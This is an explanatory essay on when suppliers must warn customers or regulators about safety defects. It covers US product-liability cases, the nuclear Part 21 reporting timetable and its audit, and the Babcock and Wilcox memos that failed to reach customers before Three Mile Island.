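# When suppliers must tell customers about safety defects, and who decides

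## What a defect notice is and what has to be decided

A defect notice is a message from the firm behind a product saying that the product is unsafe, or may be. Makers of reactor parts, aircraft, medical devices and farm machinery all send them, whether to a government regulator, to the organisations that use the product, or to both. Whom a firm must notify, and how soon, depends on the industry and the country. A notice does the most good before anyone is harmed, when the firm may be the only party that knows anything is wrong.

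In an invented case, a firm makes relays, the switches that start a backup cooling pump when the main pump stops. One of its engineers tests a relay that a plant sent back for an unrelated repair and finds that the contacts stick after long exposure to heat. The purchase contract required a heat-resistant coating, but the firm shipped one production batch with a different coating. Fifty sites use relays from that batch, though no pump has yet failed to start.

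The firm is the *supplier*, which designs or makes a product or part and provides it to others. The plants are its *customers*, the organisations that operate what the supplier provides. A regulator oversees the plants and perhaps the supplier. The people at risk work at the plants or live nearby, and most of them have no contract with the supplier and cannot inspect a relay. In artificial intelligence, an *AI developer* is a firm that trains an AI model and provides it to others. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses such a model or system in its own product or work.

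### Four decisions

Before a supplier issues a warning, someone has to decide whether the finding warrants a review, whether it is serious enough to report, whom to tell, and who may overrule these decisions.

The engineer might open a formal file, mention the sticking contacts to a colleague, or blame them on an unusually harsh test. Without a file, the relay stays in service though nobody has judged it safe. Something similar seems to have happened at Textron, a golf car maker, according to evidence its opponents presented before trial in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2012). In July 2003, a lawyer wrote to Textron on behalf of the family of a person who had died falling off the back of one of its cars. The family wanted a warning placed there. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently did not pass the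 information on within the company. Three years later, Roderick Jenks fell from the back of another Textron car at a racetrack and was seriously injured.

If the relay reaches review, it is treated as a *deviation*, a departure from the specification whose effect on safety nobody has yet judged. The coating is wrong, but a relay in an air-conditioned room may never get hot enough to stick. A *safety defect* is a fault in a supplied product that could cause serious harm, whether or not it has done so. An internal review body (a committee, a board or a single officer) decides whether the deviation is a safety defect. US nuclear law has the same two steps. Under eCFR's *§ 21.3 Definitions*, part of the government's online code of regulations, a deviation in a delivered part counts as a defect if an evaluation shows it could create a "substantial safety hazard".

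Some products have safety defects even when they are built exactly as designed. In 1993 an Iowa farmer, Leo Lovick, stood under the folded wing of a cultivator to pull out its locking pin, and the wing fell on him. In *Lovick v. Wil-Rich*, Justice Cady (1999) traced the design defect to the position of the lock, which brought operators under the wing. Checking the machine against its drawings would not have revealed this defect.

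The *reporting threshold* is the level of seriousness or likelihood above which a supplier must report a defect. For consumer products in the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires a firm to report once it has information that would reasonably support the conclusion that a reportable defect exists, without waiting until it is certain. The firm is also responsible for what a reasonably quick investigation would have found, even if it did not investigate.

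A *reporting clock* is a deadline together with the event that starts it, and the starting event can matter more than the number of days. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Duty To Report Questions* gives firms 24 hours after they obtain reportable information, plus a reasonable time to investigate if they are truly uncertain whether they have any. Under the eCFR, nuclear suppliers have five working days after the evaluation ends to inform a director or *responsible officer*, the executive who carries the legal duty to report. Neither clock necessarily starts when an engineer sees a relay stick.

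Suppose the review body decides that the relay falls below the reporting threshold and the engineer disagrees. A senior executive could reverse the decision, if the firm has a way to appeal to one. A regulator or customer might also object, but only after learning that the question had come up, and a supplier that decides not to report ordinarily tells neither. Outsiders can read and check a report, so a mistaken decision to report is found quickly, while a mistaken decision not to report can go unnoticed for years.

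### Telling a regulator and telling customers

An *incident report* is an account of something that has already gone wrong, usually sent to a government body. The relay supplier has no incident to report, or even a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not), because no main pump has stopped while its backup relied on a sticking relay. A law that covered only incidents would require nothing of this supplier until a backup pump failed to start.

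A *customer notice* is a message from a supplier to its customers that describes a defect and what to do about it. In a *recall*, the supplier also takes back, replaces or corrects the product.

Suppose the relay supplier reports the defect by telephoning the regulator. It may then have done everything its reporting rule requires. In the nuclear definitions, "notification" means a call to the operations centre of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a written report to the Commission's document desk. The statutory duty summarised in the eCFR is also to notify the Commission, and it doesn't apply to anyone who actually knows that the Commission already has adequate information. Operators at the fifty sites will still count on the backup pump until the regulator passes the message along or the supplier writes to them as well. If they knew of the fault, they could replace the relay or post someone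 beside the pump, which the regulator's duty desk cannot do for them.

Letters to customers may not reach them. In *Straight v. Hagie Manufacturing*, Presiding Judge Greer (2026) described two letters from Hagie, a maker of crop sprayers. In June 2018 the company told customers of "a potential safety issue" in which cracks might form where the front legs joined the frame. It recommended an inspection and offered free repairs, even for machines out of warranty. In August 2019 it told owners to have the front legs replaced and to inspect them daily until then. Jay and Lori Straight, who had bought their sprayer second-hand and whose axle broke in 2020, dispute that they received either letter.

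### Why suppliers know first, and why they may hold back

Each plant sees its own relay and perhaps a spare. If the relay sticks during a routine test, a technician will probably replace it and think no more about it. The supplier receives the returned units from all fifty sites and has the drawings, test records and batch numbers that would show that three separate failures had the same cause. American courts rely on this difference in knowledge. *Warning! Failure to Read this Article May Be Hazardous* (Bowbeer, Lumish and Cohen, 2000), a guide for lawyers who defend manufacturers, records the presumption that the maker is best placed to know its product's foreseeable dangers. Cady likewise based the duty to warn on superior knowledge and described its purpose as evening out what the two sides know.

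In the cultivator case, Wil-Rich had made about 35,000 of the machines since 1971. It received its first report of a wing falling on an operator in 1983 and eight more after that, and at least two of the operators died. A farmer with one cultivator had no way to know that these accidents kept happening.

Even when several customers report the same damage, its cause can be unclear. In *Hoeker v. Arba International LLC* (Michigan Court of Appeals, 2026), several buyers had told a seller of imported electric bicycles that the bikes had arrived with damaged front forks. The seller warned no one, and another customer later crashed when, by his account, the forks buckled on a speed bump. The trial judge thought it "equally reasonable" to blame shipping or a faulty part, and dismissed the claim. The appeal judges sent the case back, holding that if both explanations were reasonable, it was still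 an open question whether the seller had taken reasonable care.

This doubt gives a supplier an honest reason to wait. Fifty plants might shut down over a relay that would have worked, and customers who receive several false warnings may stop reading them. The other reasons to wait are less defensible. Repairs cost money, especially when the supplier pays to fix machines long out of warranty. Customers may take the notice as a sign of poor work and buy elsewhere. An injured person's lawyer can also show a jury a letter that admits the danger.

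A supplier that doesn't warn its customers also takes a legal risk. Wil-Rich began putting a warning label on new cultivators in 1988 but didn't start a campaign to reach existing owners until 1994, the year after Lovick's injury. It argued that the owners were hard to find. Its competitor Deere & Company, which sold a similar machine, had begun tracing owners in 1983, and Wil-Rich had known of that programme since 1987. On those facts, Cady held that the jury could properly consider punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

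### The duty to warn where no special statute applies

Many products fall under no statute that makes the supplier report a defect. In the United States the obligation then comes mainly from tort law, under which an injured person can sue for compensation, and specifically from the *post-sale duty to warn*. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law courts often adopt, set out its terms in section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A seller is liable for harm that its failure to warn after the sale has caused, if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. Such a person would do so when four conditions all hold:

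1. The product carries a substantial risk of injuring people or damaging property, and the seller is aware of this or ought to be.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they do not know of the risk.
3. A warning can effectively reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The conditions about finding and reaching people are there because warning them is much harder once goods have left the factory. Lovick was using another man's cultivator, which was twelve years old and had changed hands at least once. The trial judge had told the jury, in effect, that a maker who learns of a dangerous defect must warn those it will affect. Cady and the other justices found this instruction too simple because it left out the practical obstacles. They adopted section 10 for Iowa, set aside a verdict of just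 over $2 million and ordered a new trial.

The relay supplier faces almost none of those obstacles, because its invoices list fifty addresses and there is a trained operator at each. Courts hesitated over the post-sale duty largely because of the cost of tracing scattered users, which is a minor concern when a supplier sells to a known list of businesses. A dispute would centre on whether a fault that has never stopped a pump is a "substantial risk", and whether that risk justifies the trouble of warning customers.

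Most US states imposed some version of the duty by 2014, according to Lens's *Warning* (2014). Lens opposes making the duty depend on the facts of each case, because courts will then more readily find that a small manufacturer should have sent a warning. A small manufacturer has fewer users to trace, so its warning costs less, while a large one can argue that a warning would be too expensive. The objection has some force, but a large manufacturer's defect usually endangers more people, which counts against the manufacturer under the fourth condition.

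Illinois is an exception. In *Jablonski v. Ford Motor Co.* (2011), the state's supreme court found that a trial judge had erred by giving the jury section 10 almost word for word. A maker in Illinois has no duty to warn of a defect first discovered after the product has left its control. The duty continues after sale only if the maker knew or should have known of the hazard at the time of manufacture. The relay supplier's duty there would depend on what it should have known about the coating when it made the batch. The court also noted that a manufacturer in Illinois has no duty to recall a product unless a statute or regulation requires it or the manufacturer has voluntarily undertaken to do so.

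Even where section 10 applies, nobody rules on the supplier's decision until someone is harmed and sues. The judge then checks for evidence of each of the four conditions. If there is evidence for all four, a jury usually decides what a reasonable seller would have done. Lovick was injured in May 1993, but the Iowa Supreme Court did not order the new trial until January 1999.

A case ends before that stage if the defect has not caused the right kind of harm. When the Straights' axle broke, their son was driving the sprayer but was not hurt. They sued Hagie for negligent failure to warn, among other things, and lost on every claim. Greer applied the economic loss doctrine, which keeps a buyer from suing in tort when a product has damaged only itself. The farm chemicals lost from the tank did not count as separate damage, because the court treated them as part of a working sprayer. The couple's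 remedy, if any, lay in contract, and the warranty had expired in April 2016. Greer relied on an earlier Iowa case about a house whose roof might have collapsed but had not. The judges in that case accepted that the roof was a hazard but refused the owner a tort claim because "that risk has not come to pass".

The fifty plants are in the same position as the owner of that house. They could not use section 10 to make the supplier tell them about the coating, even if they suspected a problem. If every relay happens to work until a technician replaces it, no court will ever examine the supplier's decision.

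## Nuclear suppliers: the reporting procedure step by step

If the fifty sites are American nuclear plants, the relay supplier may have to report the coating before any pump fails. The duty comes from section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Compliance with safety regulations* (2022). It applies to the individual directors and responsible officers of any firm that builds, owns or operates a licensed nuclear facility or supplies its components. Any of them who obtains information "reasonably indicating" a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard must "immediately notify" the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. They must also report a "failure to comply", meaning a breach of the NRC's rules that relates to such a hazard, but section 206 does not require anyone to tell customers.

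Congress left the details to the NRC, which issued them in 1977 as Part 21 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 21). The current text is in eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*.

### Which parts and which faults

Part 21 applies to *basic components*. At a plant licensed under Part 50 or Part 52, the NRC's older licensing rules, a basic component is a structure, system or component, or part of one, that affects a safety function needed to assure:

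- the integrity of the reactor coolant pressure boundary, which holds in the pressurised cooling water;
- the capability to shut the reactor down and keep it safely shut down; or
- the capability to prevent or limit accidents that could expose people outside the site to radiation doses comparable to those in other NRC rules.

The relay qualifies if the plant relies on its pump for any of these. Safety-related services such as design, analysis, testing and consulting also count, so a firm that sold a plant only a faulty cooling calculation could have to report it.

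A relay from an ordinary catalogue is a *commercial grade item*, and Part 21 exempts its supplier. Before a plant can use the relay for a safety purpose, someone has to *dedicate* it, which means establishing by inspection, testing or analysis that it will perform its safety function. The manufacturer, an outside firm or the plant itself may do this, and whoever does it must evaluate and report defects. If someone else dedicates the relay, the manufacturer does not have to report a change of coating, even if it knows more about the change than anyone else, though it may do so voluntarily.

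A *substantial safety hazard* is a loss of safety function that causes a "major reduction in the degree of protection provided to public health and safety". Part 21 does not define "major" by a number or probability. For instance, a plant might have a second backup pump with a relay from another batch, and the definition does not specify how much that should reassure an evaluator.

A relay that matches its contract would not contain a deviation, even if the contract specified the wrong coating. Part 21 covers some of these cases because its definition of a defect also includes a condition involving a basic component that could contribute to exceeding a safety limit in the plant's operating licence.

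### From discovery to the written report

The eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* (section 21.21) sets the timetable. Every firm under Part 21 must adopt procedures for evaluating deviations, but each designs its own. The reactor maker Babcock and Wilcox had also designed its own before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when its procedure failed.

Suppose the engineer sees the contacts stick on Monday 2 February 2026, and the firm finishes writing up the problem on Thursday 5 March. The reporting period starts on 5 March because Part 21 defines "discovery" as the completion of the document that first identifies the deviation. It doesn't specify how many days the firm has to complete that document.

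The supplier must then evaluate the deviation as soon as practicable, and no later than 60 days after discovering it. If the evaluation finds a defect, the supplier must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days. The officer must notify the NRC's operations centre within two days of being informed, by telephone or by fax (still the preferred method), and must send a written report within 30 days of being informed. The regulation sets this starting point for the 30 days, although the NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 21*, a paperwork filing from about 2013, at one point describes them as running from the first notification. The officer may have someone else send the notice but remains responsible for it.

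| Day | Date in 2026 | Latest lawful step | Who then knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Mon 2 February | The engineer sees the contacts stick | The engineer |
| 0 | Thu 5 March | The firm completes the document (discovery) | Supplier's staff |
| 60 | Mon 4 May | The evaluators conclude that there is a defect | Supplier's staff |
| 67 | Mon 11 May | Staff inform the responsible officer | The officer |
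| 69 | Wed 13 May | The officer telephones or faxes the NRC | The NRC |
| 97 | Wed 10 June | The officer sends the written report | The NRC, in detail |

The longest lawful delay from discovery to the written report is therefore 97 days, plus a day if a public holiday falls among the five working days. In this example, the delay is 128 days if counted from the engineer's first observation. A supplier is not automatically entitled to all of this time, because it must evaluate as soon as practicable. If it finishes the tests on day 10, holding the result until day 60 would breach that requirement.

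A supplier that cannot finish its evaluation in 60 days can instead send the NRC an interim report by day 60, describing the deviation and giving a date for completing the evaluation. Part 21 puts no limit on that date. If the relay supplier needed heat tests that ran until 28 October, its written report could lawfully arrive on 4 December, 274 days after discovery, though the NRC would have known of the problem since May. The NRC's filing estimated 28 interim reports a year, up from 2 in its previous estimate, alongside 48 full written reports.

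### Who tells the fifty plants

On 10 June the NRC has a full report, but the fifty plants may still not have been told about the defect, because Section 21.21 does not require a supplier that has confirmed a defect to tell its customers. The written report must give the number and location of the affected components, the corrective action, and any advice that the supplier has given or will give to purchasers. A supplier that has given no advice and plans none can truthfully leave the advice item blank.

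Part 21 is written on the assumption that suppliers will notify their customers, since it requires them to keep a copy of any such notice for five years. Customers can also learn of a defect from the NRC, whose staff check the reports for faults that might affect other plants. The agency warns the industry about significant ones through information notices, generic letters and bulletins. It also posts incoming reports on its *Part 21 Reports* web page, which lists them by year back to 1995. From 2010 to 2012 the agency received 228 reports on 144 separate issues. However, Part 21 sets no deadline for passing on a warning, and operators who rely on the web page have to remember to check it.

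### When the supplier cannot judge

The relay supplier may know the temperature at which the contacts stick but not how hot the relay cabinet gets at each plant. Under section 21.21(b), a supplier that decides it lacks the capability to evaluate a deviation must inform the purchasers or affected plants within five working days of that decision, so that they can evaluate the deviation themselves. Section 21.21(b) does not itself require the supplier to tell the NRC.

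If the supplier decided on 4 May that it could not judge the coating, it would have to tell the plants by 11 May. Each plant would then document the deviation and have up to 60 days of its own to evaluate it, and the fifty plants might reach different answers. Section 21.21 requires a supplier to warn its customers only when it cannot assess a fault, not when it has confirmed one. This makes sense as a way to get the evaluation done, because the plants have the facts the supplier lacks. It does much less to protect the plants, since an operator needs to know about a confirmed fault at least as much as a possible one.

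The supplier also decides whether it is capable of doing the evaluation. A supplier that preferred not to alarm its customers could assume a mild cabinet temperature, finish the evaluation and clear the relay. The NRC has presented the route mainly as relief for small firms, which can hand over an evaluation they cannot afford to do. In its filing, it expected one such notice a year in total from about 350 suppliers. That figure is a rough estimate of paperwork, but it suggests that suppliers seldom use the route.

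### Penalties and records

Under section 206, anyone who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC faces a civil penalty in an amount set by the Atomic Energy Act. Wilfully violating the reporting rules, or conspiring to do so, can also be a crime. These penalties give a responsible officer a personal reason to report a defect that the company would prefer not to disclose.

They do much less about a mistaken evaluation. Staff have to inform the officer when they find a defect or a failure to comply, or when they need an interim report. If they wrongly clear the coating within 60 days, nobody has to tell the officer, and an officer who doesn't know about the defect has not knowingly failed to report it. The rule is stricter for plant operators and other licence holders, because the NRC can fine them for failing to notify it even if nobody acted knowingly.

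The main check on a supplier's decision not to report is the record of its evaluation. A supplier must keep its evaluations of all deviations, including those it judged harmless, for at least five years, and a list of its purchasers for ten years after delivery. NRC inspectors may examine these records, the supplier's premises and the components. An inspector could therefore read the file on the coating and ask why the evaluators assumed a cool cabinet. The NRC said it required evaluations to be kept for five years because, in its experience, three years was too short to trace recurring defects. It expected firms to spend 34,705 hours a year on Part 21, including 25,190 on record-keeping.

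This check is limited by the number of organisations under Part 21, which was about 2,000 when the NRC made that estimate. The file may also be gone if a relay sticks in the sixth year after an evaluation, and no file would exist if the engineer only mentioned the contacts to a colleague.

Suppliers must post section 206 on their premises for employees to see. They must also post the regulations and their own procedures, or a notice of where to find them. An engineer who disagrees with an evaluation can telephone the NRC directly, and the agency will withhold the caller's name as far as the law allows. Purchase contracts must state when Part 21 applies, so a firm several steps down the supply chain should know that it has the duty.

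### The 1991 revision and the Inspector General's audit

Much of this timetable dates from a revision that took effect in October 1991. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-76* (1991), the revision set time limits for evaluating potential defects and for suppliers to inform purchasers who would have to do the evaluation themselves. It also gave first notices and written reports the same deadlines as a parallel rule for plants under construction.

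The revision also aimed to reduce duplicate reporting, and this part of it caused trouble for years. Plant operators already sent the NRC reports of certain events under sections 50.72 and 50.73 of its regulations. The revised Part 21 lets an operator meet its defect-reporting duty by evaluating potential defects and reporting them "appropriately" under those event rules. But the thresholds differ. Part 21 covers defects that *could* cause a loss of safety function, while the event rules do not require a report of a single failed component if a duplicate was available to do its work. If one of a plant's two backup pumps fails because of the coating, the operator may have no event to report, even though the same relays are installed at forty-nine other sites.

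In 2010, the NRC's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, examined how the agency was applying Part 21 (*Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21*, 2011). NRC staff had already found 24 event reports from a ten-month period that had implications under Part 21 but had not been reported under it by operators. The auditors picked out 11 reports from an overlapping period. Staff agreed with them on five, and either disagreed or could not tell on the other six. The number of missed defects is therefore uncertain, though in all of these cases the NRC had at least received an event report.

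The operators' own accounts are stronger evidence. As standard practice, companies running at least 28 percent of the US reactor fleet reported defects under Part 21 only when the event rules also required a report. Control room logs from three reactors also indicated that for every safety-related component failure operators reported, several more fell below the event threshold. Some of those failures were probably due to ordinary wear, but nobody outside the plant could tell which.

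The auditors blamed the NRC's documents. A notice published with the 1991 revision stated that if an event was not reportable, the evaluation alone met the obligations of Part 21. Guidance from 2000 went further and suggested that spare parts still on the shelf might be the only items that needed a report under Part 21 but not under the event rules. Some of the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at the plants, read the rules the same way. The routine inspection programme did not require them to check defect reporting. While the guidance remained unclear, the NRC chose not to cite operators for these lapses, and it had not fined one for them in at least eight years.

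The audit covered operators, so it is not evidence that suppliers were hiding defects. But the auditors warned that when an operator does not disclose a failure, the manufacturer and other plants may never learn of it. The unable-to-evaluate route has the same weakness because it leaves the decision to the same operators.

The auditors' first recommendation was to revise Part 21 to match section 206 fully. NRC staff began work on a new rule but stopped in April 2016 at the Commission's direction (NRC Office of the Inspector General, *Status of Recommendations*, 2018). In April 2018 the staff instead issued guidance endorsing a document written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The Inspector General's office decided that this met the intent of the recommendation and closed the audit. The provision that lets operators rely on the event rules is still in Part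 21.

### Part 53 and the overhaul of 2025 and 2026

On 30 March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for reactors. Its defect-reporting section, 53.605 (eCFR, *Reporting of defects and noncompliance*), applies to firms with a permit to build a reactor or a licence to manufacture one. It also applies to firms with a combined construction and operating licence, until the NRC makes the finding that ends the construction stage. Companies that supply components to these projects remain under Part 21, which the NRC amended on the same day to include them.

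Section 53.605 sets the same deadlines as Part 21, but a firm must also report a significant breakdown in its quality assurance programme if the breakdown could have produced a defect, whether or not it did. For example, a reactor builder that stopped checking coatings on incoming parts might have to report that lapse even if every part turned out to be sound, which Part 21 would not require. Section 53.605 also lets firms send the first notice by email and requires them to keep evaluations for at least ten years instead of five. As in Part 21, the written report must list any advice given to others, but the section does not require the firm to give any.

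Further changes may follow from Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025 and which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists three rules that affect Part 21:

- **The Sunset Rule**, already complete, puts expiry dates on selected provisions. The NRC (2025) traced it to a separate order on energy regulation. In Part 21 it applies to section 21.4, under which only a written interpretation by the NRC's General Counsel binds the Commission. That section lapses on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC extends it. The reporting deadlines have no expiry date.
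- **A rule for microreactors**, which are very small reactors, would amend Part 21 along with some twenty other parts. The NRC proposed it in May 2026 as *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*.
- **A broad rule on reactor licensing and oversight**, proposed in September 2026, deals with defect reporting directly. According to Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, the NRC intends it to "clarify and update defect and noncompliance reporting requirements" and to reduce routine reporting and record-keeping.

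The third could matter most to suppliers. A clearer Part 21 might settle the confusion that the auditors found. Lighter record-keeping could weaken oversight if it applied to the files on deviations that suppliers had judged harmless, because inspectors have little else to check. The NRC's summary, as Hale reported it, does not specify whether the deadlines or those files would change. In September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final rule, four months after the executive order's deadline.

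The NRC is also losing the people who would enforce whatever rule emerges. Staff have been leaving faster than usual, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. An inspector could challenge the relay supplier's evaluation only by noticing that the assumed cabinet temperature was too low.

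## Three Mile Island: a warning the supplier did not send

Part 21 was about two years old on 28 March 1979, when operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania turned down the emergency cooling of a reactor that was losing water. Part of the core melted, in the most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power. Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, knew that operators at another customer's plant had made the same mistake eighteen months earlier, and one engineer had warned colleagues in writing that the mistake could damage a core. Customers did not receive the company's guidance until a week after the accident.

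President Carter set up a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Three of the engineers testified before it under oath in July 1979, and the Kemeny Commission's *Transcript of Proceedings* (1979) records their testimony.

### Davis-Besse, September 1977

A reactor of this type keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stay liquid far above its usual boiling point. A tank called the pressurizer, connected to the cooling loop, holds water with a cushion of steam above it. Operators normally judge whether the loop is full by the water level in this tank. If a valve at the top of the tank sticks open, steam and water escape, the pressure drops, and hot water elsewhere in the loop begins to boil. The steam takes up more room than the water it replaces, so it pushes water up into the pressurizer. The level there rises, and operators can believe the loop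 is full while the reactor is running short of water.

Operators also had a reason to avoid a full pressurizer. It has no steam cushion, which makes the system "solid". Pumps that keep forcing water into a solid system can raise the pressure until the safety valves open, and those valves may then fail to close.

On 24 September 1977 a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio led to a loss of feedwater, which carries heat away from the cooling loop. Pressure rose and the pressurizer's relief valve opened, as it should. But a relay was missing from the valve's controls, so the valve rapidly opened and shut at least nine times until it broke and stayed open. As the pressure fell, emergency pumps started forcing water into the loop (high pressure injection). The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rising and cut the pumps back.

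After about twenty minutes the operators realised that the relief valve was open, and they shut a second valve to block the leak. Roughly half an hour later the water level dropped, and they turned the pumps up again. The reactor had been running at no more than about 9 percent of full power, so there was little heat to remove.

### The memos and where they stopped

Babcock and Wilcox sent Joseph Kelly, an engineer in its Plant Integration unit, to investigate. After two days at the plant he described the sequence of events to about thirty colleagues in Lynchburg, Virginia. He did not remember giving an opinion, or being asked for one, during the meeting on whether the operators should have cut back the pumps. Afterwards Bert Dunn, who managed the unit that analysed emergency core cooling, told him that cutting them back could have damaged the core under other conditions.

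After a second event involving the emergency pumps at Davis-Besse, on 23 October, Kelly went to the company's training instructors. They told him they taught operators to check level, pressure and temperature together before stopping the pumps. None of them could explain why the Davis-Besse operators had done otherwise. Their answers reassured him about the training but not about the company's written instructions.

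On 1 November Kelly sent a memo to seven people, asking "what guidance, if any" the company should give its customers. He proposed that operators leave the pumps on unless the pressurizer level was rising, the coolant temperature was steady or falling, and the pressure was at least 1,600 pounds per square inch and rising. He asked the recipients for their thoughts. Kelly testified that none of them gave him any, though Dunn believed he had given Kelly his in conversation.

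Only James Walters, in the customer service department, answered the memo in writing, after his manager handed it to him. He replied on 10 November that the operators had acted correctly "considering how they had been trained". He assumed, as he thought operators generally did, that pressure and water level would move in the same direction during a leak. He also asked what going solid, or filling the system completely with water, might do to the reactor vessel. He later said he had been worried about the analysis and paperwork, which could keep a plant shut for a long time.

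This reply contradicted what the instructors had said. If Walters was right, the problem was much bigger than one plant, because operators at the company's other customers would trust the same misleading level. Kelly saw the conflict but concluded that Walters was confused. He took the problem to Dunn without going back to Walters or the instructors.

Dunn wrote to Jim Taylor, the licensing manager, on 9 February 1978. Dunn (1978), in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, called it fortunate that Davis-Besse had been at very low power with nearly fresh fuel. At full power, with fuel that had been in use for some time, he thought it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He wanted operating procedures to let operators stop the pumps in only two situations:

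- The low-pressure emergency pumps were delivering more water than the high-pressure pumps could, and had done so steadily for ten minutes.
- The pressure was back to normal (2,200 or 2,250 pounds per square inch), and the water leaving the reactor was no hotter than usual (605 or 630°F).

Neither condition depends on the pressurizer level. In the second, the water is too cool to boil at that pressure, so steam bubbles cannot be holding the level up.

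Taylor regarded the memo as a request to change a procedure and redirected it to customer service. Someone from that department, probably an engineer sent by Walters, proposed a different rule that the department thought more practical. Operators would leave the pumps on for a set number of minutes and then stop them only when the water was more than 50°F below its boiling point. Dunn accepted this and confirmed it in a second memo to Taylor on 16 February. He and Kelly believed the matter was settled and the instructions would go to customers.

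Walters still had an objection, which he never raised with Dunn. Pressure and level can also fall without a leak, when the cooling water gets too cold and shrinks. If operators then kept the pumps on for a fixed time, they might fill the system, force the safety valves open and cause a leak.

On 3 August 1978, almost six months after Dunn's second memo, Walters's manager, Don Hallman, sent Bruce Karrasch, the manager of Plant Integration, a memo that Walters had drafted. Hallman asked whether a solid pressurizer could produce a damaging pressure spike, and what harm water would do as it surged through the relief valve's pipes into the tank beyond. He also mentioned that the core could be uncovered if the existing policy continued. Hallman asked Karrasch for an answer a couple of times, but Walters knew of no reply. Karrasch later told Dunn that he had told customer service to go ahead, though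 Dunn did not know when.

Dunn learned of Hallman's memo only after the accident, and told the Kemeny Commission that his reaction was not printable. He agreed the two questions were worth checking. But the worst result he could see from leaving the pumps running was broken equipment at a plant that could still recover, while stopping them too early could destroy the core. The company could have sent the rule in February with a note about the unresolved questions. Instead it gave customers no new guidance while those questions remained open.

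Meanwhile, a customer had raised part of the same problem. In spring 1978 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, sent Babcock and Wilcox a report by one of its engineers, C. Michelson, on small leaks. Dunn's unit concluded that its own analyses already covered the effects Michelson described, and the company sent its first technical answer in January 1979. In the Kemeny Commission's *Designations from the President's Commission Deposition of Bert M. Dunn* (1979), Dunn accepted that a small part of Michelson's report raised his own concern.

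On 14 February 1979, six weeks before the accident, NRC staff and customers met in Lynchburg to discuss pressurizer levels that fell too low. A commissioner told Dunn at the hearing that Metropolitan Edison, which ran Three Mile Island, had sent a representative. Dunn took part in the meeting but did not bring up misleadingly high levels. He said in his deposition that he had not thought of it because he believed his company had dealt with the problem. He added that raising it would have diverted the meeting from its purpose.

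### The Preliminary Safety Concern procedure

Babcock and Wilcox had a formal procedure for handling possible defects under Part 21, which began with a form called a Preliminary Safety Concern. David Mars, a licensing engineer, explained it to investigators in November 1979. The NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* gives his account:

1. An employee filled in the form, and the employee's manager checked it for completeness and accuracy and signed it. Mars was unsure whether a manager could block it.
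2. The licensing department logged the form, assigned an engineer and sent copies to twelve units.
3. Technical staff evaluated the concern, with no time limit. The units that had received the form then had about a week to comment on the evaluation.
4. The managers of quality assurance and Plant Integration reviewed the revised evaluation and signed it if they concurred.
5. The licensing department informed the vice president who served as responsible officer. He had to acknowledge this in writing, but nobody asked him to concur.
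6. If the concern was reportable, the licensing manager either telephoned the NRC or told the customer, which had 48 hours to notify the agency.

The fifth step made it harder for a vice president to suppress a finding that his staff thought was reportable. However, Dunn testified that the vice president heard of a concern only after others had declared it reportable.

Before the accident, employees filed about 20 of these forms a year, and about one in five proved reportable. The rest included concerns that were unrelated to safety, already known to the NRC or duplicates of an earlier form. Employees could also withdraw a concern if they documented the withdrawal. About four reportable concerns a year is few for a company that designed whole reactors, but that figure alone does not show whether the evaluations were too strict. Nobody filed a form for the Davis-Besse warning, so these figures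 do not include it.

Kelly said he did not file a form because the instructors had reassured him, he was not sure there was a safety concern, and he thought people such as Dunn were better qualified to judge. He did not send his memo to the licensing department either. Dunn regarded the matter as a "highly possible concern" for safety, but he preferred memos and personal contact to the formal procedure and would have filed a form only if they had failed. After 16 February, he thought his informal approach had worked.

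A form would have gone first to Taylor, who received Dunn's memo anyway, but it would also have required an evaluation and a decision. If the procedure worked in 1978 as Mars later described it, Karrasch would have had to decide whether to sign the result. Nobody had to answer a memo, and Kelly, Dunn and Hallman each sent one that went partly or wholly unanswered.

Some recipients also judged a concern's importance by the form in which it arrived. Henry Bailey, a licensing engineer copied on Dunn's first memo, told the NRC's investigators about a different warning sent as a memo. He said he would have expected a Preliminary Safety Concern if it had been important. An engineer who chose a memo to get a quicker answer could therefore lead the licensing staff to think the problem was minor.

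The investigators were looking into two safety analyses that the company had not formally done. In December 1978 one of its engineers had suggested keeping this from the NRC and Toledo Edison, which ran Davis-Besse. The staff interviewed said they saw no hazard, and several feared the NRC would overreact to a technicality. Raymond Lukin, a service manager, said that after Three Mile Island he would certainly file a concern on the same facts, although the company's technical position had not changed.

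### The accident and the guidance that followed

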